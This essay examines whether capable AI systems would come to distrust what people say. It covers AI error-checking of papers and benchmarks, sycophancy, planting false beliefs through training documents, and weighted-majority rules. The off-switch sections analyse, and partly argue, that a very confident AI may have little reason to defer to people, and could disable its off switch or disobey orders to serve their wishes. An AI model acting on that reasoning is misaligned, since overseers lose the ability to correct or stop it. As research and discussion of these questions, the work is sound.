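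The models also often gave the same alternative answers. A model that tends to answer "Paris" whenever a question rules out a capital will do well, except when asked what is not the capital of France.

People don't normally ask questions like these, so a person who received one in a text message might assume the "not" was a typing error and answer "Madrid." The models may have done the same. But inside the models the "not" does weaken support for "Madrid," though sometimes too little, which looks more like a failure to follow the word than a decision to overlook it. Luna and Sonnet 5 were also not the strongest models OpenAI and Anthropic had by late 2026, and the strongest ones may do better.

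The trouble extends beyond odd questions about capitals. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy changed dramatically when negation was expressed with the word "not" instead of a prefix, like the "un" in "unlikely," although the meaning stayed the same. It also describes earlier studies. Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only training in following instructions helped. Elkins and Chun found in 2026 that, in ethical decisions, open models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and every time when it contained a compound one.

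The Seoul researchers tried a remedy, training models to move further from their original answer the more confident they had been in it. The models then repeated that answer less often, and lost less general ability than they did under more standard retraining. This fixed part of a language error, and the best the researchers could hope for in other subjects was to do little damage.

### Jagged intelligence

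In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. The chatbots told him to walk, according to *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026).

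The chatbots had no trouble with the words, but they missed that the car had to get to the shop as well. If language includes understanding what a speaker means in context, this was a basic language error. Otherwise, the chatbots had excellent language but showed less common sense than a child.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this in 2024. He meant that AI systems do some things extremely well by human standards and fail badly at others, and that it isn't always obvious which things they will fail at. He contrasted them with people, whose abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood.

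The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. How many does he have? The small ones still count, so the answer is 190, but subtracting them gives 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on school problems with irrelevant details like this. The mistake may come partly from a habit that is useful in conversation, where people usually mention things because they matter. A listener who hears about five small kiwis therefore has some reason to think they affect the answer.

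Much of the unevenness probably comes from how developers train the models. Mahowald and colleagues observe that grammar improves dramatically with more text, while reasoning and common sense improve less consistently, so developers have turned to more specialised training. In one method, reinforcement learning, a model works through thousands of problems and learns which approaches succeed. Metz explains that this works well for mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, and less well for philosophy or creative writing. A model's strength in mathematics therefore depends heavily on practice at mathematics, as well as on its fluency.

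Weak spots can also disappear quickly. Many that people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by the time Metz wrote in April 2026. One that remained was ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Ordinary people can solve all of them, but the leading AI systems scored under 1 percent when the puzzles came out that March. In November the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

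By then AI was solving mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, although a mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026).

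AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

Models have done less well at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts on 60 percent of the pairs, or about 55, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would match the experts on 46 pairs on average, and on 55 or more about one time in 25, so it is uncertain whether even the best model was better than guessing. When Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance,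 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which did so well on the puzzles, scored below chance.

### Which skill comes last

Given the calculation about a machine's weakest skill, the bundling claim could come true only if language was the last skill to reach the human level, and most of language plainly wasn't. Mahowald and colleagues date grammatical writing to about GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2's sentences were well formed even when they made little sense. Bensinger said this kind of ability came sooner than he and Yudkowsky had expected.

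Whether the last language errors count as late, however, depends on whom the models are compared with. TASTE compares them with experts, and most adults would probably do no better than chance at picking the better safety proposal. On "not" and the trip to the repair shop, models did worse than ordinary adults. Compared with ordinary adults, errors in understanding are among the last weaknesses models have left, and an AI that finally stopped making them would probably already be better at mathematics than nearly everyone alive.

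This is the best case for the bundling claim, but the AI's lead would still be a matter of timing. The mathematical skill came largely from practice on problems with checkable answers, and separate training that taught no mathematics partly fixed the trouble with "not".

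## Do capable AI systems find what people say mistaken?

According to the pessimistic argument, a far better reasoner than people would find many of their claims false or badly supported. No AI system yet reasons far better than people about everything, but several teams have had AI systems look for mistakes in large amounts of human writing, and the systems found them almost everywhere.

### Mistakes in nearly every paper

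In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers about AI from two leading conferences and a journal. One GPT-5 reviewer read each paper for objective mistakes, such as a wrong sum in a table or a step in a proof that doesn't follow, and another removed false alarms from the list. The researchers told both to ignore matters of opinion, such as whether the work was new. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in all but 19 papers.

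A text can be mostly right and still be very likely to contain a mistake. Suppose that 1 percent of a writer's claims are wrong, and that the errors occur independently of one another. The chance that a text of 100 claims contains no mistakes is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of such texts contain at least one. With 500 claims, more than 99 percent of texts contain a mistake, and the average text contains five.

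The checker's results are similar. A research paper can easily have several hundred checkable statements, counting equations, table entries and references, so 99 percent of papers could contain mistakes even if 99 percent of their statements are correct.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. A writer who has misunderstood a definition will get several claims wrong at once. If mistakes came in runs of ten, only about 10 percent of the 100-claim texts would contain any, although 1 percent of all claims would still be wrong. In the AI papers, mistakes seem to have been spread fairly evenly. If they had fallen on papers by chance, an average of 4.66 per paper would have left about 24 of the 2,500 papers with none, which is close to the actual 19.

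Most of the mistakes were minor, like a reference to the wrong equation. The checker marked the ones that might change a result or mislead a reader, and it reported at least one such mistake in 24 percent of the papers from one conference and 36 percent of those from the journal. For example, one paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the real figure must have come from its training.

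Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 of the mistakes the checker reported by hand and agreed with 263, or 83 percent. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. If both rates hold for papers in general, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper are real, and a typical paper contains about 6.5 real mistakes. The checker would then miss roughly three real mistakes for every false one it reported.

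These rates are rough. The people who checked the reports had also built the checker, and they took the 316 reports only from papers where it had reported something serious. The mistakes they planted may also have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an earlier, much smaller test, in which Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers and language models found seven of the errors.

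Bianchi and colleagues also found that papers contained more mistakes over time. At NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. They suggest that researchers are writing more hurriedly and that reviewers are overloaded. But by 2025 many researchers were also using chatbots to help them write, so chatbots may have made some of the newer mistakes.

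### Half of the alarms were false

Wikipedia is a better sample of what people say about the world. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE that takes a statement from the encyclopedia and searches the rest of it for contradictions. For instance, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year his title was created.

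CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen statements, and people who checked those 44 confirmed 23. That is 3.3 percent of the sample, but with a sample this small the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5 percent. The estimate is a minimum, because CLAIRE may have missed some.

The other 21 alarms were false. CLAIRE raised false alarms on only 3 percent of the 677 statements without a confirmed contradiction, but real contradictions were about equally rare, so roughly half of its alarms were wrong. Counting every alarm as a real contradiction would put the share of contradicted statements at 6.3 percent, nearly twice the confirmed figure.

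In any field where people are mostly right, an AI judging their reliability may doubt more true claims than false ones. Suppose that 1 percent of a speaker's claims are false, and that the AI spots 60 percent of the false ones but also wrongly doubts 1 percent of the true ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it will doubt 60 that are false and 99 that are true. If it didn't know its own rate of false alarms, it would conclude that the speaker was wrong about 1.6 percent of the time. A far better reasoner would presumably raise fewer false alarms, but it would need to raise extremely few before it could safely trust its doubts about everyday statements.

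The study also doesn't measure what share of Wikipedia is wrong, because it counted contradictions, not falsehoods. Some of the 23 contradicted statements were probably correct, with the mistake elsewhere in Wikipedia. And a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia mentions would never show up. The study does suggest that most of Wikipedia's statements are consistent with each other.

Many of the conflicts were small. In a larger collection of 331 contradicted statements, more than half involved numbers that didn't match, and 42 percent of those differed by only one, often in a date. Dating a battle a year early is usually close enough in conversation, but readers of an encyclopedia expect the exact year, so CLAIRE was right to count these.

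CLAIRE was most useful for searching. Semnani and colleagues found that people are generally good at judging whether two statements conflict, but slow to find the page where the conflict is. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE's help. CLAIRE was less impressive at judging statements by itself. Given one contradicted statement and one sound one, it would rate the contradicted one as more suspicious about three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing. Its advantage over the editors was reading speed, and the editors were still needed to tell the real contradictions from the false ones.

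### Wrong answers to hard questions

People make far more mistakes on hard questions. Researchers measure AI systems with sets of questions called benchmarks, and experts write the answers for the hardest benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. Its organisers meant it to be the last academic exam of its kind that AI would need, and they wanted each question to have one clear answer that was easy to check.

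Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with subject experts. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't settle whether the remaining 689 were sound. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect marking. But GPT-5.2's score on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed rose from 14 to 52 percent, and its score on the whole set rose from 33 to 43 percent. Those questions must make up about a quarter of the set, since a 38-point gain on them raised the overall score by 10 points. The other models' scores give nearly the same fraction.

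So on about a quarter of the questions, an expert had written a faulty question or a wrong answer, and models had been losing marks for being right. Zhai and colleagues also measured the gap between how sure a model was and how often its answers were marked correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's gap fell from 63 to 28. But it still got nearly half of them wrong, so it couldn't have replaced the experts who decided the right answers.

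Models had some part in those decisions. The reviewers had several models try each question eight times and looked for questions where the models and the official answer disagreed sharply. This would tend to find more mistakes that had lowered the models' scores than mistakes that had raised them. Zhai and colleagues also all worked for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. But human experts made the final decisions, and every model gained by a similar amount, including those of Alibaba's competitors.

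One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to say that an expert was wrong. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by letting a quicker model draft the text and having the main model accept or reject each piece. The question was how often the main model would accept a piece if both models were the same. The official answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers a little differently in the two roles. The revised answer is always. The question's author was right about real chips but wrong about the method in theory, and the question didn't make clear enough which it was about. An AI that marked the author as ignorant would have been mistaken.

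The 689 unsettled questions also make mistakes hard to count. Among the questions that didn't pass as they stood, reviewers in mathematics could usually tell whether an official answer was right, and they judged 37 percent of the answers wrong. Reviewers in engineering, the humanities and the social sciences mostly couldn't tell. A listener that has to label every claim true or false will call many unsettled claims false for no good reason.

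Mathematics benchmarks have had the same problem. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original problems written by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page. These made up 42 percent of the collection, even though expert mathematicians had already vetted it.

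These figures make experts look less reliable than they are, at least for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer nearly always meets that condition. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 760 of the 950 sound ones. The organisers keep the other 190 and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so about 21 percent of the questions they keep are faulty, although the experts were wrong only 5 percent of the time.

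The same thing could happen to an AI that paid attention mainly to claims it disputes, because people who agree with it tell it nothing new. Those claims would include most of people's mistakes but only a few of the things they got right.

### Fifteen thousand pages of proof

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished checking what may be the longest proof ever written by people. It gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote it in 24 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

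Most of the problems Axiom found in the published articles were slips such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and unstated conditions. It also counted 34 departures from the published argument that were more serious, about one for every 440 pages. The most important was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a 1986 proof by Walter depended on a claim that is false for one group, which has 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and got around the problem by proving a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976.

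The classification itself survived unchanged despite the mistakes in its proof. Treating the proof as a chain would suggest the opposite, since an argument with 100 necessary steps, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, is flawed 63 percent of the time. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Mathematicians in the field had used the classification for decades, and a wrong list would probably have led one of them into a contradiction. They were right about the result partly because of this evidence, which was not in the proof's 15,000 pages.

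The group with 58,800 elements shows that the step was wrong, so there is no question of a false alarm. A missing step is less clear-cut. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a Fortune article, describes how Axiom's system found a gap in the proof of a famous 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who had taught the theorem dozens of times, called his colleagues about the gap, and they told him that it made sense and that Aumann knew this. Whether the proof was "broken" depends on how much a proof may leave to its readers. Aumann's colleagues could fill the gap themselves, so to them it was a minor imprecision, like saying "three o'clock" at 2:58.

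Math, Inc. does the same kind of work as Axiom. Scientific American reports that the company gave its system the published proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, and the system turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The company's systems can also find and correct minor errors in the papers they translate. As systems like these process more of mathematics, they will find many mistakes, most of them harmless.

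### What models expect of people

In all of these projects, somebody told an AI to look for mistakes. How much an AI trusts people without that instruction is a separate question.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared leading models of the time with a large record of people's choices between gambles. For example, many people would take a certain $10 over a 60 percent chance of $20, even though the gamble is worth $12 on average. The models' answers favored the option with the higher average much more consistently than people's choices do, whether the researchers asked them to predict a person's choice or to simulate one.

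Liu and colleagues also compared the conclusions that models and people draw from someone else's choices, and found that they agreed closely. People tend to assume that others act rationally, so the models had learned the same generous assumption. It can lead to misreadings. For example, a listener who thinks that no sensible person would refuse the gamble may conclude that the person who took the $10 didn't believe the odds, when they just didn't want to risk going home with nothing.

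The study is about choices, not statements, and preferring a certain $10 isn't clearly a mistake. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a model will form a low opinion of people just by reading what they write. It also seems possible to train the assumption out of a model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. The trained model predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models did.

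Models can also learn to take some sources more seriously than others, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They put one of two meaningless strings of characters in front of each statement in a set of training texts. One string appeared before statements that agreed with the rest of the training material, and the other before statements that didn't. They then trained the model on new statements with the same two strings and nothing else to show which were right. When asked about the new statements, the model made more use of those with the string that had gone with reliable statements. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

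Ordinary text has many features that could serve the same purpose as those strings, such as a journal's name or a lot of capital letters. If models pick up on these, they could come to give less weight to some kinds of writer without anybody intending it. That would be distrust of particular sources, based on their track record, and not of people in general.

But models don't necessarily judge evidence by the features people would use. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied mostly on how relevant a page was to the question, and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

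### Believing false documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model will believe what it is trained on. They wrote false claims, had a language model produce many documents that treated each claim as true, and trained a model on those documents. Then they checked whether the model used each claim in rough estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it stuck to the claim when challenged. They also looked for differences in the model's internal activity between the planted claims and things it had learned earlier.

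Many planted claims behaved much like the model's real knowledge on all of these tests. The method worked badly for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. The model gave these up more easily, and its internal representations of them differed from those of its real knowledge.

A sensible person would react in roughly the same way. They would believe hundreds of consistent reports that a distant city had moved its marathon to October, but not hundreds of reports that water flows uphill. However, one person with a language model can now write hundreds of consistent reports in an afternoon, and a model that treats them as the work of hundreds of people relies too heavily on human writing.

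### Agreeing with people who are wrong

The best-known problem with chatbots in conversation is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested several chatbots for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one test, after a chatbot answered a question, they told it they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

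They traced part of the problem to training. Developers improve chatbots by having people compare answers, then rewarding the kind that people prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and sometimes choose a well-written answer that flatters their opinion over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised almost anything they said.

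Later models are much harder to mislead, but they still sometimes accept false claims. For their *BrokenMath* test, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) changed problems from that year's mathematics competitions so that the statements were false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false statement and "proved" it 29 percent of the time.

GPT-5 is also the model that Bianchi and colleagues used to find mistakes in AI papers. It was good at finding errors in a proof when asked what was wrong with it, but when a user gave it a false statement and asked for a proof, it often wrote a supposed proof. The wording of the request may explain much of the difference. A student who sees "Prove that..." in an exam assumes that the statement is true, and is usually right to. Models spend a lot of their training on problems like that.

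Sycophancy isn't always a sign that a model trusts people, because a chatbot might work out that a user is wrong and agree anyway. A more capable one would be better able to do this. The planted documents are better evidence of trust, because Slocum and colleagues found that the false claims often looked like ordinary knowledge inside the model, rather than something it was only going along with.

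A chatbot can be very good at disagreeing with people when instructed to. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained their reasons. Most then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds, while a control group talked to it about something else. Among those it tried to persuade, belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, for example from 80 percent sure to about 64 percent. The drop was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The conversations didn't reduce belief in theories that were true.

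The chatbot could do this because it took people's reasons seriously and answered the particular details that had convinced them, which general articles debunking a theory can't do. But its success depended on its instructions. In a study from early 2026, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, it was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at raising belief.

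All this suggests that current models trust people too much, or at least defer to them too much, more often than they trust them too little. They overestimate how sensibly people choose, accept false documents as true, and help users try to prove false claims. They are most critical of people when asked to be.

Capable AI systems sometimes trust people too little. In November 2025 Karpathy described telling a pre-release version of Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it disputed the date. When he showed it news articles, it accused him of faking them. He then realised that he hadn't switched on its search tool, and once he did, the model looked up the date and apologised. People hardly ever get the year wrong, and Gemini 3 needed access to the current date, rather than better reasoning, to confirm that he was right.

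## How much weight should a better reasoner give to what people say?

When Gemini 3 argued with Karpathy about the year, its training data conflicted with what he told it, and it gave his word too little weight. For simple questions, there is an exact rule for how much weight to give a source. Under that rule, a listener can benefit from a source far less reliable than itself, and a few such sources together can outweigh the listener's own opinion.

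### Adding up opinions

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which seem equally likely at first. Someone who gets such questions right with probability *p* says that the answer is A. They would say this with probability *p* if the answer is A, and 1 − *p* if it is B, so A is now *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as B. If the person is right 90 percent of the time, the odds for A are 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1.

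If another such person independently says A, the odds rise ninefold again, to 81 to 1. If that person says B instead, the odds go back to even. Logarithms turn this multiplying and dividing into adding and subtracting, so each source gets a weight of

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the best choice is the answer whose supporters have the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), worked out the rule for groups such as the managers of a firm, who share a goal but differ in judgement. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, prove the same theorem.

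A person who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.2, and an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time has a weight of 6.9. If one such person disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right falls only from 99.9 to 99.1 percent. If two disagree, it falls to 92.5 percent, and if three do, to 58 percent. Four people have a combined weight of 8.8, which is more than the AI's. If all four disagree with the AI, it should change its mind, because it has only a 13 percent chance of being right even though each of them makes a hundred times as many mistakes.

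A source's weight depends only on how often that source is right, so an AI that becomes a better reasoner has no reason to give people less weight than before. Its own weight does go up, but only by 2.3, about the weight of one more person, each time its error rate falls tenfold. An AI that was wrong once in a million times would have a weight of 13.8, and seven independent people could still outweigh it.

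Shapley and Grofman show how much a group can gain from its weaker members. In their example, two people are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. The group is right 90 percent of the time if one of the best two decides alone, 87.7 percent if all five have equal votes, and 92.7 percent if the votes are weighted correctly. With those weights, the three weaker members can break a tie between the stronger two but can't outvote them when the two agree.

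Sometimes a source can't affect the result, but whether an AI can safely ignore it depends on who else has an opinion. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55, 60 and 70 percent of the time, and the group does best by letting the third decide everything. But if the first person improves from 55 to 65 percent, simple majority voting becomes the best method, and the second person, who is still right only 60 percent of the time, now matters as much as the others.

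A source that is right exactly half the time on yes-or-no questions has a weight of zero. A source that is right less often has a negative weight, so if somebody is right about a subject only 40 percent of the time, a listener should lean slightly towards the opposite of what they say.

Agreement between people is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has a hundred possible answers, and anyone who gets it wrong is equally likely to give any of the 99 wrong ones. Two people would then hardly ever make the same mistake by chance. Two people who agree would outweigh the AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time, while on a yes-or-no question it took four. Real people share mistakes more often than this, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others.

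The rule also requires the listener to know how reliable everyone is, including itself. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) and *Towards Group Learning* (2022) study what happens when the listener has only estimates. An AI that was right 99 percent of the time but believed it was right 99.9 percent of the time would give itself a weight of 6.9 instead of 4.6. It would then overrule three people who agreed with one another when it should defer to them. This mistake is realistic, since GPT-5.2 was far more confident on *Humanity's Last Exam* than its scores justified.

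### When people make the same mistake

If four people say that a pill cures colds because they all read it in the same magazine, their agreement means little. Suppose that everybody believes the same false story on one question in twenty, that people otherwise make mistakes independently, and that each person is still right 90 percent of the time overall. The combined weight of four people who agree then falls from 8.8 to about 2.7, which is hardly more than one person's weight and far too little to outweigh the AI.

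Adding more people lowers the weight. Twenty people who all agree have a weight of only 1.9, less than one person has alone. If they were thinking independently, at least one of the twenty would usually have made a mistake, so complete agreement suggests that they all heard the same story. Shapley and Grofman describe an extreme case in which one of three advisers is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, because one of them is.

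For ordinary cases, they propose sorting people into blocs whose members influence one another, working out how reliable each bloc is, and treating each bloc as a single voter. An AI could count everyone who read the magazine as one source, with a weight that depends on the magazine. To do that, it has to find out where people got their beliefs, and people often don't remember.

A similar result applies to numerical estimates. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, *J* experts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to only *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, four experts are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and a hundred to just under two, so asking more experts of the same kind soon adds little.

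An AI has a reason to consult people even if other AI systems are more accurate. A hundred copies of one model would make nearly all the same mistakes, so an AI would learn very little from their agreement. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* shows that in large forecasting groups, diversity can make up for some lack of accuracy. People may make more mistakes than a second AI, but because they learned about the world by living in it, they may share fewer of the first AI's mistakes.

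An AI that learned from people's writing may share their mistakes. If a myth appears in thousands of the texts it read, it may have picked up the myth too, and then its agreement with people is almost no extra evidence. Its disagreements are more informative, because it must have had some reason to reject what most of those texts claimed.

### What people know best

On some subjects, people would be more reliable than a far better reasoner. Suppose a dental AI can tell from an X-ray whether a tooth hurts and is right 80 percent of the time, while the patient is right 99.5 percent of the time. If each is weighted by the natural log of the odds of being right, the AI has a weight of 1.4 and the patient 5.3. It would take four such AIs, making their mistakes independently, to outweigh the patient.

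People also have an advantage in knowing what they want, though a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. They also describe research in which people judged which choice in a puzzle was rational, then sometimes contradicted that judgement after hearing an argument for one side. A woman who says she wants a quiet birthday is probably right, but she may give a different answer if someone has just asked her about loneliness.

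An AI that carries out plans for people needs to know both the facts and their wishes. It may be 99.9 percent sure that a hip operation would go well but only 80 percent sure that the patient would think the result worth a month on crutches. Its confidence that the operation is a good idea for that patient then can't be much above 80 percent, however much it knows about medicine.

### The off switch

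In a 1951 radio talk, Turing wondered whether people could keep intelligent machines under control "by turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop them, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

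Their game has a robot and a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan and can do one of three things. It can carry out the plan, which gives the person some benefit *U* that may be negative. It can switch itself off, which gives a benefit of zero. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the person to let it continue or switch it off.

Suppose the robot is considering painting Maria's kitchen yellow while she is out. It believes there is a 70 percent chance that she will love the colour, worth +1, and a 30 percent chance that she will hate it, worth −1. Painting now has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the robot waits for Maria, and she always knows what she will like, she approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person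 who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

But people make mistakes. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the plan is good, and *q* the probability that Maria judges it correctly, whichever it is. The kitchen gets painted if the plan is good and she judges correctly, or if it is bad and she judges wrongly. Waiting is therefore worth

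*pq* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − 1,

while going ahead is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If *p* is above one half, waiting is better only when *q* is greater than *p*. With *p* at 70 percent, waiting is worth 0.6 if Maria is right 90 percent of the time and 0.3 if she is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 for going ahead.

If Maria says no, the robot can compare its own weight, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with hers, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), as in the weighting rule. If hers is larger, her objection should change its mind, so it is worth waiting to hear it. If its own is larger, it would still believe in the plan after she objected, so letting her decide can only do harm. That appears to justify going ahead without asking when an AI is 99.9 percent sure and the person is right 90 percent of the time.

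It doesn't when the plan could do much more harm than good. If a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one costs *L*, waiting is better whenever

*L* × *q*/(1 − *q*) > *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 99.9 percent and *q* at 90 percent, waiting is better if a bad plan would do more than 111 times as much harm as a good one would do good. Suppose an AI is 99.9 percent sure that a folder contains only rubbish, and that deleting it would save its owner a minute. If a mistake would destroy eight hours (480 minutes) of work, the AI should ask first, even though the owner is a hundred times more likely than the AI to be wrong about the folder.

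Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a less harmful pattern of human error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. The person lets a plan worth *U* continue with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>), where a larger *β* means a worse judge. With *β* equal to 1, the person lets a plan worth 0.1 continue 52 percent of the time and a plan worth 5 continue 99 percent of the time. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less sure what the person wants, and less reason when the person judges badly. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler doesn't know when to stop a car, so the car shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch.

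This is a problem for anyone hoping that a very capable AI would defer to people. As it learned more about what they wanted, *p* would rise while *q* stayed the same, and eventually it might have as little reason to defer to us as we have to defer to toddlers. In the game, an AI that is completely certain what a plan is worth has a reason to wait for a person only if that person never gets it wrong.

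Designers can't solve this by making the AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had more options to choose from. For example, a robot that has to ask Maria about forty shades of yellow saves her little work.

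They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it had other ways to learn them, it might disable the switch, use those instead, and then decide for itself. Maria's robot could lock the door and look through her photographs to see what colours she wears.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot to have any beliefs and the person to make any pattern of errors, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the game so that either side can have incomplete information. Even a person who reasons perfectly can make a bad decision with too little information. For example, if a navigation system knows that a bridge has just closed and its driver doesn't, the driver may sensibly reject the detour that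 would get her there soonest.

### Mistakes and wishes

In the off-switch game, the person makes the final decision if the robot waits. But an AI could also listen to an instruction and then do something else. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to work out what she wants and then does what serves that best. They proved that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot of the second type does better than the obedient one, provided it models the person accurately.

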